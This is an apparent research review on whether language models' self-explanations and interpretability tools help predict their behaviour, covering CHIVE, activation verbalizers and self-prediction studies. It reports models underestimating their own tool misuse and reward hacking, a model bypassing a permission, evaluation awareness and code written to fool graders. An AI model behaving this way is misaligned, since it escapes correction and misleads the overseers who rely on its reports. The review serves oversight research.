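All the predictors in that study were models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth also tested 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 and a normalised gain of 5%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

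The participants' comments suggest why. They did well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up, but a persuasive detail could mislead them. One explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from this that the model would judge police work to be dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

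Two model judges gained far more than people, about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. The judges may have gained partly by guessing more often, because they could abstain when the information didn't allow a prediction. On questions that people also answered, a judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A high score with model judges is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

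Hong and Roth were mainly interested in how the choice of follow-up questions affects the result. Language models wrote three of their seven sets of questions. The other four sets used changes from pragmatics, the study of how context and wording affect meaning. They replaced a key word ("car" with "sports car"), changed a quantity ("all birds" to "some birds"), added a background fact or overturned an assumption in the question. Without explanations, participants' predictions were right 82% of the time when a quantity changed but only 36% when an assumption was overturned. Explanations raised accuracy by 6 percentage points when the follow-up added a fact and lowered it by 2 points on the questions written by GPT-3.5. With 100 predictions for each type of question, these small changes could easily be chance, but the differences in difficulty between types are too large to dismiss as chance.

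### Which edits make an explanation look good

Testing an explanation on slightly edited inputs checks consistency, because the explanation has to match what the model does next. It also tests the smallest step of generalisation, because the explanation was about one input and the test uses another. Suppose a model says, "I said she would leave because of her short time at the company." This explanation fits the original answer whatever the true reason was. Testing it requires changing her time at the company to see whether the answer changes, or changing something else to see whether the answer stays the same.

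Mayne and colleagues tested how far this generalisation extends for Qwen3-32B and found that the gain declined steadily as the number of features that differed between records rose from one to five. They also tested questions about social stereotypes, with edits written by a language model. The gain there was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each in the main study. An explanation that helps predict a model's answers on very similar records may therefore be much less useful for records that differ more or for other kinds of questions.

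The normalised gain depends on the mixture of edits as much as on their distance. Suppose a model's answer depends on two features, and its explanation correctly describes the first but omits the second. Without the explanation, predictors are right 60% of the time. With it, they are right 95% of the time when the first feature changes but only 40% when the second does, because the explanation leads them to expect no effect. The table shows the normalised gain for three mixtures of edits.

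| Share of edits that change the described feature | Accuracy with the explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 74% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 19% |
| 10% | 45.5% | −36% |

The explanation and the model are the same in every row. Someone who edited only the features that the explanation names would find it excellent and miss the omission. Mayne and colleagues found a real omission of this kind when Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a woman earned more than $50,000. Its explanation did not mention race or marital status, but its prediction changed when those features did.

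This is a good reason to choose the edits without looking at the explanation. Sampling from existing records does this, but only where suitable records exist. For ordinary conversations, somebody has to find out which changes are worth trying.

### Finding causes in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks automated that search in *Would this change your answer?*. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in a model and then edits the prompt to find the cause. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, so nobody has planted a cue or knows the cause in advance.

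CHIVE first samples 30 responses from the target model to each prompt. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads them and picks out behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, such as "does the response misstate the range?" The investigator then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit, the target produces 30 new responses, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the same question to them. Finally, a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's conclusion, and CHIVE keeps only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

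One investigation concerned Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had to explain an animation script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies this number by 10, rounds the result down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually went through these steps correctly but then summarised the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator tried the following edits, among others.

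| Prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Both renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Both renamed, to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Both renamed, to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
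| Request to find bugs added | 43% |

The first edit shows that the names matter, since nothing else about the function changed. The other edits show that neither name causes many errors without the other, and that "upper" and "lower" cause many errors although they share no letters with a fixed trigger phrase. The investigator concluded that Gemma relies on names that together suggest the limits of a range, even when the arithmetic contradicts them. The rest of the script is not responsible, because the error is about as common without it.

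The result in the last row is mixed. The investigator took it as evidence against the idea that Gemma avoids mentioning bugs to seem helpful, because the error remained common. But the request roughly halved the error rate, so something about how Gemma approaches the task seems to matter too. The team expects many of the written conclusions to be partly wrong or incomplete, and bases its evaluation only on the measured effects of edits.

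CHIVE can also check the reasoning that a model writes before answering. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity may still have played a part, but the model, like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, did not mention the effect of position.

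### Do tools that read activations help?

The team then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor model read the conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. To reduce the influence of sampling noise, the team counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought each edit promising enough to try.

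Some predictors could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, an NLA and a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation into a few active features, each with a short description. The table gives the probability that a predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a false one, for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Chance is 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
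|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The team also found no improvement on Qwen3-8B, with more or fewer tool calls, or after Claude Fable 5 had optimised the prompts and settings overnight. For the main test, the team had removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results it could not reproduce. This filtering could have biased the comparison, but the tools did not improve scores on the full set of 4,433 claims either.

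The predictors used what the tools gave them. In one conversation, Gemma recommended the model MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that adding a requirement to answer in natural language would change the recommendation. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor correctly predicted that the requirement would have no effect.

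In another conversation, Gemma had to look up the goals of a Twitch streamer without being told which one, and it entered the channel name "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Gemma had evidently copied it from there, because it stopped using the name when the default was changed. But the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is a famous streamer. The predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA's descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

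The descriptions seem to fail mainly because they mention the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, a judge found an NLA description that stated the connection for only three. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictions made from the conversation improved the score by only 0.001, so they were almost entirely redundant. Without a stated connection, predictors with the NLA tended to conclude that an edit wouldn't matter, so their accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

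The original models' own explanations did not help on these tasks either. The CHIVE team suggests that Mayne and colleagues may have found gains because a decision about a record with about ten listed features is easier to explain than a strange mistake in a long conversation.

### How far the negative result reaches

Three of CHIVE's four authors work at Anthropic, which uses these tools to assess new models, so they had little incentive to find the tools useless. CHIVE gives several reasons not to conclude that the tools are useless, the most important being that the test is a proxy. Anyone who can run the model can answer the test's questions without a tool, by trying the edit and seeing what happens. Developers use interpretability tools mostly where no such check is available, for example to find out whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour.

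Predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment, so the result doesn't apply to methods that intervene in the model. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The connection between cause and behaviour may also be in the activations in a form current tools fail to describe, or it may be in the model's weights, which none of these tools reads.

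In a blog post about *Would this change your answer?*, the team adds that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have a more distinct representation of what it is doing, so a tool would have more to find. Developers also often want to know what a model believed, which the experiments did not test directly.

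The team recognises that the last reason is weaker than it looks. For example, Anthropic has reported that a model saw its bypass of a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it seen the bypass as illegitimate. That is a prediction about an altered situation, and the tools failed to improve predictions of this kind. The team therefore recommends treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. It also notes that most of the case studies in Anthropic's published assessments don't include a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools added.

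## Whether the explanation is about this model at all

Researchers can compare how well an explanation predicts a model's behaviour with how well various outsiders predict it, including someone who reads only the transcript. If an outsider does as well as the explanation, predicting the behaviour that well didn't require any information the outsider lacked. The conclusion researchers can draw from a tie therefore depends on what information the outsider had.

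| Outsider | What it has | What a tie means |
|---|---|---|
| Input-only reader | The text the model processed, plus general knowledge | The test doesn't require information from inside the model |
| Generic question | The same question, asked about AI agents in general | The answer is no better a guide to this model than a description of AI agents |
| Other models' answers | What other models predict about themselves | The answer could have come from another model |
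| Cross-trained model | Records of this model's earlier behaviour | Anyone with the records could have learned as much |

Only the cross-trained model has learned about the model in question, so a tie with it is much less damaging than a tie with the others.

### Reading the activations or reading the text

Millicent Li and colleagues compared two verbalization methods with a reader given only the input. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into another run of a model and requires no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the activations from a whole text. Karvonen and colleagues later scaled up this approach in their activation oracles.

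The benchmark tested simple facts. For example, the target would process a text about the United States, and the verbalizer had to name the country's currency from the activations. The input-only reader was the same model, given the text instead of the activations. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reader and LIT were both right 64% of the time, and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the reader scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

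The activations only had to convey "United States", since the verbalizer could supply "dollar" from its own training. To check that questions could be answered this way, the team trained a model to rebuild the text from the activations, then had another model answer from the rebuilt text. This method was right 82% of the time on currencies, against 78% for LIT with activations from the same layer, but it did worse than LIT on some other subjects, such as athletes' positions (58% against 68%).

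A better test needs facts that only one of the two models was trained on. Millicent Li's team trained target models, but not the verbalizers, on biographies of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. When the attributes followed stereotypes suggested by people's names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the team shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%, and with made-up names and attributes every score was zero. Verbalizers that received activations from a model trained on the shuffled facts matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so their answers were probably guesses based on the names.

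The team also trained only the verbalizer on the made-up people, so the target had no facts about them to reveal. LIT still answered correctly about 27% of the time across the six attributes, compared with about 24% when both models had learned the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would score 10% or somewhat more. The target's knowledge seems to have made little difference to LIT's answers.

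These results come from small models and older methods, so other verbalizers may do better. In the secret-word tests, for example, accuracy above chance must come from the activations. But a correct answer doesn't by itself show where the verbalizer got it.

The same control can weaken claims about self-report. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models received evidence against something they knew, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The original researchers used the activations to measure how strongly the model held each belief, and sorted the results into three groups. They then gave the model 30 examples, asked it to predict the group for new cases, and took success as a sign that it could observe its own beliefs. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the model's initial vectors for words such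 as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. For the strength of the original belief in Llama 3 70B, the classifier was right 50% of the time and the model 46%. The classifier had more training examples, but its success shows that the task doesn't require access to internal states.

Singh and colleagues also tested reports of "injected thoughts". In these experiments, researchers add the vector for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model detects anything. The text is the same with or without the injection, so an input-only reader can't do the task. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified this as an injected thought too. The models may therefore be detecting that something is unusual without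 identifying it as a change to their activations.

### Nine tests of what models know about themselves

An answer can go beyond the input text and still have nothing to do with the particular model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested for this with nine evaluations, run between June and August 2026. These cover demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy, reward hacking (choosing an answer the model believes is wrong to earn more points), misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's policies, transferring the airline's customers to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The twelve model entries come from six labs. Six of the entries are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

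Each evaluation has several conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is an academic subject. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in the subject, and after each right answer a user insists that a different option is correct. The rate for the subject is the share of right answers that the model abandons. Blandfort and Pawar had models predict these rates, then calculated the correlation between the predicted rates ŷᵢ and the measured rates yᵢ:

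r = Σ(ŷᵢ − m̂)(yᵢ − m) / √[Σ(ŷᵢ − m̂)² · Σ(yᵢ − m)²]

Here m̂ is the average prediction and m is the average measured rate. The correlation measures whether a model predicts higher rates where it misbehaves more, but not whether its predictions are too high or too low overall. If a model gives way on 20%, 40% and 60% of its right answers in three subjects, and predicts 5%, 10% and 15%, the correlation is 1 even though each prediction is a quarter of the measured rate. If all the predictions are the same, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which the study counts as a correlation of zero.

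The measured rates are noisy too. With 20 questions, a model whose true rate is 30% will often score 20% or 40%, so even perfect predictions would not correlate at 1 with the measured rates. The *noise ceiling* is the correlation expected from perfect predictions. If two rounds of measurement would correlate at 0.64, for example, the ceiling is √0.64, or 0.8. Blandfort and Pawar left out any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71, because noise then causes more of the variation in measured rates than real differences between conditions do.

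The researchers chose wordings and settings using one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the frozen remainder once, to avoid fitting their methods to the results. Of their 13 expectations, nine held, one held partly and three failed.

Llama-3.3-70B's results on sycophancy illustrate the comparison. When asked in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer, Llama answered 0 for every subject, so its estimates can't rank the subjects. It did better when it was given the exact questions and predicted its behaviour on each. Averaged by subject, these predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. But the average rate at which other models changed their answers, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, correlated with Llama's rate at +0.37.

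The overall results follow the same pattern.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' average answer about themselves, with the exact test questions | +0.35 |
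| Other models' average measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour better when they saw the exact questions, but even then their answers about themselves were no more predictive than their answers about AI agents in general. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance.

Averaging many answers cancels out individual errors, so the +0.35 is weak evidence that other models describe a model's behaviour more accurately than it does. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a difference of only +0.02, where real self-knowledge should have produced a clear gap.

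A small gap would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each model's behaviour the other models don't account for:

share = 1 − (r_others / c)²

where r_others is the correlation with other models' average behaviour and c is the noise ceiling. The share was only about 0.04 for factual knowledge, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. For demographic bias it was 0.76, so there was plenty to know, yet asking about the model and asking about agents in general both scored +0.26. The share was highest, about 0.97, for breaking airline policies. There the self-predictions scored +0.11 and the generic ones −0.09, but with seven conditions per model this is very weak evidence of self-knowledge. The models also saw only the start of each airline conversation,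 so they had to forecast the rest.

One objection is that a model asked about AI agents in general may just imagine what it would do itself, especially if the description still addresses it as "you". Blandfort and Pawar checked this on the six smaller models by rewriting the descriptions in the third person. With the exact questions, the correlation was +0.37 when the final question was about the model and +0.38 when it was about agents in general. They also tested whether the difference between each model's two answers matched how its behaviour differed from the other models' average. Across four versions of this comparison, the correlations lay between −0.03 and +0.05, so asking about the model itself added essentially no information about how it differs from the others.

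The answers may still contain a little self-knowledge. After accounting for other models' average behaviour, predictions made with the exact questions still correlated at +0.12 with what the model did, mostly because of demographic bias and sycophancy. But good judgement about the questions could also produce this correlation, if the other models' behaviour didn't already reflect that judgement.

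### Reliable answers with a flattering bias

Random answers don't explain the weak results. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions and compared one half of the answers with the other, the reliability was between 0.8 and 0.95, so most of these self-reports would pass a test of self-consistency.

The answers were also consistent across models. In the evaluation on misusing tools, every model consistently denied that it would do so. This was accurate for GPT-5.5, which never used a forbidden tool in the test conditions. The models that did use forbidden tools underestimated how often they would by 42 percentage points on average. A reader who had only the models' answers could not have told which models to trust.

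The study's averages leave out GPT-5.5 on this evaluation because its rate is always zero, and a correlation can't be calculated when one variable never changes. This is reasonable for a test of whether a model can tell its riskier situations from its safer ones, but it means a well-behaved model gets no credit for truthfully saying it would behave well.

Asking models about themselves did change the level of their answers. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is flattering, models rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar did this analysis after seeing the test results, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the comparisons they planned.

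Asking a model about AI agents in general instead of about itself gives less biased answers on average, but the errors are no smaller. Predictions from a description missed the true rate by an average of 25 points when the question was about the model and 27 when it was about agents in general. For reward hacking, models' answers about agents in general were 31 points above their own true rates, while their answers about themselves were only 2 points too low. The generic question has been recommended as a way to get the same information with less bias, but someone who needs an actual rate can't assume it will be more accurate.

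The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', though a moderate improvement would fall within the margin of error. The study also couldn't rule out evaluation awareness. A model that recognised a test and behaved better than usual could have predicted its ordinary behaviour correctly and still scored badly.

### Training an outsider on the same records

Records of a model's behaviour can help an outsider as much as they help the model. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates from other conditions, the models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with that behaviour at +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting as an outsider from the same records, reached +0.28.

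In 2024, Binder and colleagues introduced a stronger version of this comparison, in which the outside model also trains on records of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. Learning to predict itself had slightly changed Llama's behaviour, so the researchers trained GPT-4o on records of the changed Llama, which should have favoured GPT-4o. They also ruled out a shortage of training examples as the reason for the gap.

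They then trained a self-predicting model to behave differently, without showing it any predictions about its new behaviour. Its predictions shifted to match the new behaviour, so it could not have been relying on a memorised description of its old behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also reports that a model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than they matched the explanations it had trained on.

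An advantage over one outsider can have other causes. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and that this alone could make one better at predicting itself. Testing a pair of models in both directions removes part of the problem. Suppose that the accuracy of model i at predicting model j is

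aᵢⱼ = sᵢ + tⱼ + p (if i = j)

where sᵢ is the predictor's general skill, tⱼ is how easy the target is to predict, and p is the advantage of predicting oneself. For models A and B,

(a_AA − a_BA) + (a_BB − a_AB) = 2p

because skill and ease cancel out. If A predicts itself with 80% accuracy and B predicts A with 70%, A seems to have a 10-point advantage. But if A also predicts B with 75% accuracy, and B predicts itself with only 65%, then p is zero and A is simply the better predictor. Real models needn't follow this simple formula, since one may have a particular talent for predicting another, but a result in only one direction is clearly weaker evidence.

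Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves in several tasks. In one, they added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, then trained models to predict whether the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer and what the answer would be without it. Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were completely correct 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same data about Qwen. In another task, the models predicted the result of replacing some of Qwen's activations, and Qwen scored 64.0% to Llama's 54.1%.

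*Would this change your answer?* reports no such advantage. The CHIVE team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model was trained separately on data about itself and on data about the other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

Other recent evidence is mostly negative. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for models that explained themselves, and suggests that an explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted other models'. The small advantage in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is harder to compare because the outside explainers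 had not been trained on the model's records.

### How much architecture explains

Singh and colleagues argue that the advantages Belinda Li's team and others report follow from the architecture. A model already works with its own kind of activations, while a different model first has to learn how those activations correspond to its own. This would give the first model a head start at interpreting them, even without any special ability to observe itself. Singh and colleagues didn't test this experimentally, but some of Belinda Li and colleagues' results support it.

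In their main task, an explainer received a direction from inside Llama-3.1-8B and had to describe what kind of text makes it active. A judge scored how closely each description matched a reference. The researchers also tested the explainers on the model's ordinary activations, which were not in the training data. In this test, another model used each description to predict where the activation would be strong, and the score is 100 times the correlation between the predicted and true patterns.

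| Explainer | Match with the reference (out of 100) | Score on ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial conversion | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target model, explained the target's activations about as well as the target did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, partly because its activations have a different length and the researchers had to convert the target's activations for it. Training the conversion beforehand to make the two models' activations similar raised the larger model's score on ordinary activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Belinda Li and colleagues suggest that similar activations predict good explanations. It is misleading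 to call the target's advantage "privileged" when a closely related model shares it.

But this argument can't explain the hint result. There, the explainers received ordinary text, so Llama had no foreign activations to interpret.

Self-simulation is a more likely explanation for that result. To predict its answer without the hint, Qwen only has to work out which letter it would choose, which it can do as it reads the question. Singh and colleagues accept self-simulation as privileged access but not as introspection in the strong sense, because the model needn't represent anything about its own processing.

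CHIVE's task is much harder to simulate. Its questions are about how often an unusual behaviour appears in long responses to an edited prompt, which a model can't easily work out before giving a yes-or-no answer. The predictors also read the original response, so the outsider had much of the same evidence. Without any training on the task, Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as the trained models just from reading the transcript. Binder and colleagues likewise failed to train models to predict properties of long outputs such as stories.

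Blandfort and Pawar propose a similar hypothesis, that the activations that produce an answer contain information about that answer, but no single run of a model contains its rate of misbehaviour across many situations. They also found a possible trace of self-simulation in their development data. When models saw the exact test questions on factual knowledge and predicted how another named model would do, their predictions fitted their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Working through the questions may have influenced the predictions, whichever model they were about. However, the self-advantage on factual knowledge in the development data largely disappeared in the test data.

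This account leaves part of the conflict unresolved. According to *Would this change your answer?*, Binder and colleagues found no advantage in their own hint setting, where self-simulation should have been possible. The choice of outsider may also matter. Belinda Li's team used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B for the hint task, while CHIVE used the version trained to follow instructions, which may learn this kind of task more easily. Researchers would need to run both versions on both tasks with the same training data to find out, and nobody has reported doing so.

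### When an outsider could have known

A model's statement about itself can be true and grounded in its behaviour even if an outsider trained on the model's records predicts that behaviour as well as the model does. Equal accuracy shows only that someone else could have learned the same thing.

Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between products, such as condos or refrigerators, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had a random weight for each of five attributes. GPT-4o saw examples of choices but never the weights. When later asked how heavily it weighed each attribute, it gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights revealed by its own choices. Guesses by a model without this training correlated at only 0.10. The reports clearly carried information about this particular model, but they don't demonstrate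 privileged access in the sense of knowledge an outsider couldn't get, because anyone with enough of the model's choices could calculate the weights as the team did.

A tie with the generic question is more serious. GPT-5.5's denial that it would misuse tools was true in the test, but models that did misuse them gave the same denial, so it did not help anyone distinguish GPT-5.5 from those models. Even here, the control shows only that the statement is poor evidence, not that it is false.

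Privileged access does not guarantee a good explanation either. By simulating itself, a model may correctly predict that it would choose B without the hint, yet still be unable to explain why.

A tie with a cross-trained model can be useful to an auditor with plenty of records, who can then question that model instead of relying on the honesty of the model under investigation. Privileged access matters most when the records lack the relevant cases, such as a rare trigger word that nobody has tried. CHIVE's null result doesn't rule out that a model could report such a word, because CHIVE's questions specified the edit to consider, whereas a model reporting an unknown trigger would have to identify it without that help.

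## Whether learning to explain carries over to new tasks

In several of the studies so far, researchers trained models to explain or predict their own behaviour and mostly tested them on new examples of the same task. An auditor needs the training to carry over further, because nobody can write training examples about an undiscovered trigger. A model could report such a trigger only if training on known causes had taught it something that also applies to unknown ones. Tests of this range from small changes in the form of the explanation to tasks, behaviour and models that the training never included.

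### From one word to several

One of the tests closest to the training task changes only the length of the explanations, making them longer than those used in training. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained two sizes of Tulu-2, an open model based on Llama 2. They used the same three kinds of explanation as Madsen and colleagues: listing the important words, blacking them out, and editing the text so that the answer changes.

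There is no stock of true explanations to train on, so Doi and colleagues made approximate ones. They removed each word of an input in turn and measured how much probability the model's answer lost:

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Here x is the input, ŷ is the model's answer and w is the word. The word with the highest I became the training label. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the label would be "hate". The model would then learn to list "hate", to black it out, or to replace it with "love".

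An explanation passed if making the edit in a new session changed the model's answer. On tweets, training raised the pass rate of the larger model's word lists from 14.0% to 25.5%. Removing the word chosen by the formula changed the answer only about 30% of the time, and when there are only two possible answers, no other single word should do better. Training therefore closed roughly 70% of the gap between the original pass rate and this limit.

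All the training explanations used a single word. When Doi and colleagues let the larger model list any number of words, its pass rate on tweets was 43.5% with training and 23.4% without. Removing more words makes a change of answer more likely, so they also compared explanations of equal length. Only the word lists improved at every length.

Practising word lists on tweets also improved the larger model's explanations on new tasks. From a starting success rate of about 18% on both tasks, it gained 7.2 percentage points at explaining its judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, and 4.4 points at explaining the topics it assigned to news headlines. Around three quarters of its explanations still failed. Practice at blacking out and editing text did not transfer reliably.

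Training on one kind of explanation often improved the others, and Doi and colleagues suggest this may reflect a broader ability. A simpler reading is that all three kinds depend on finding the same word, since the formula supplied the labels for all of them. But the model learned more than a fixed list of words, because its successful explanations often named "not" and "hate" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news.

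### Why the end point matters

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, tested transfer between sets of questions. Their idea is that a model's explanation should depend on the same words of the question as its answer did. An attribution method, which estimates how much each input word contributed to an output, ranks the words once for the answer and once for the explanation. The score is the correlation between the two rankings:

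ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [m(m² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between word i's two ranks and m is the number of words. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

The team sampled five explanations per question and trained two small Llama models to prefer the highest-scoring explanation to the lowest-scoring one. They trained the models on one set of multiple-choice questions and tested them on another. Scores on the new questions rose by 9.5% to 14.3% in relative terms. The largest gain was from 0.180 to 0.205, which still leaves the two rankings mostly unrelated.

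These gains also required the trained model to give both the answer and the explanation. When it explained the untrained model's answers, the change ranged from a 6.0% fall to a 17.4% rise. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changes in how the model answers, not only from better explanations.

The improvement mostly disappeared when Admoni and colleagues measured it with a different attribution method. Two of the methods ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings would match at the same rates on average, although Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate. The methods may therefore be measuring unrelated things, so a good score on either one is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

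Reporting only the size of a gain can make weak transfer look strong. In July 2026 work on introspection fine-tuning, transfer accuracy rose to 52.2%, where chance is 50%. That is 22 more correct answers per 1,000 than guessing would produce. If a model had started at 40% because it favoured the wrong answer, reaching 52.2% would be a gain of 12.2 points, but 10 of those points would come from losing the bias.

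### Rewarding a match with behaviour

Self-CTRL, a method developed by Pres and colleagues, does not need anyone to write correct explanations. The model answers a question about its general behaviour and separately responds to a specific input, producing each output without access to the other. A function φ scores how well the explanation predicts the behaviour, and reinforcement learning raises the average score.

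Researchers can train a model in two ways to make its explanations and responses more consistent. In explanation training, the model writes several explanations, the researchers score each one against the same response, and the update makes the better explanations more likely. In behaviour training, the model writes several responses, and the update favours those that best fit a single explanation. Researchers can also combine the two methods.

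They first tried explanation training on 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out flips for all of the coins, but to state the probability for only 50. They used 40 of the others for Self-CTRL and held back the last ten. If the model claims a probability p and its own flips contain h heads and t tails, the reward is

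φ = [h log p + t log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

The average log score is highest when p, the probability the model claims for heads, equals the share of heads. With 70 heads in 100 flips, a claim of 0.7 scores −0.61, while 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The model can therefore learn to describe its own flips without anyone giving it the true probability.

To measure success, Pres and colleagues used

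R² = 1 − Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

where p̂ᵢ is the claimed probability for coin i, pᵢ is the share of heads in the model's flips, and p̄ is the average of those shares. Claiming the average for every coin would score 0. On the ten held-out coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, almost the same as the 0.65 it reached on the 40 practice coins. A comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of all 90 other coins scored 0.62.

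If the model's flips are spread as evenly as the true probabilities of the held-out coins, this means its typical error fell from about 22 percentage points to 15. That is a clear improvement, though ten coins and one training run give only a rough estimate. The model had also practised flipping the held-out coins, though never reporting their probabilities, and the question was the same as before except for the coin's name.

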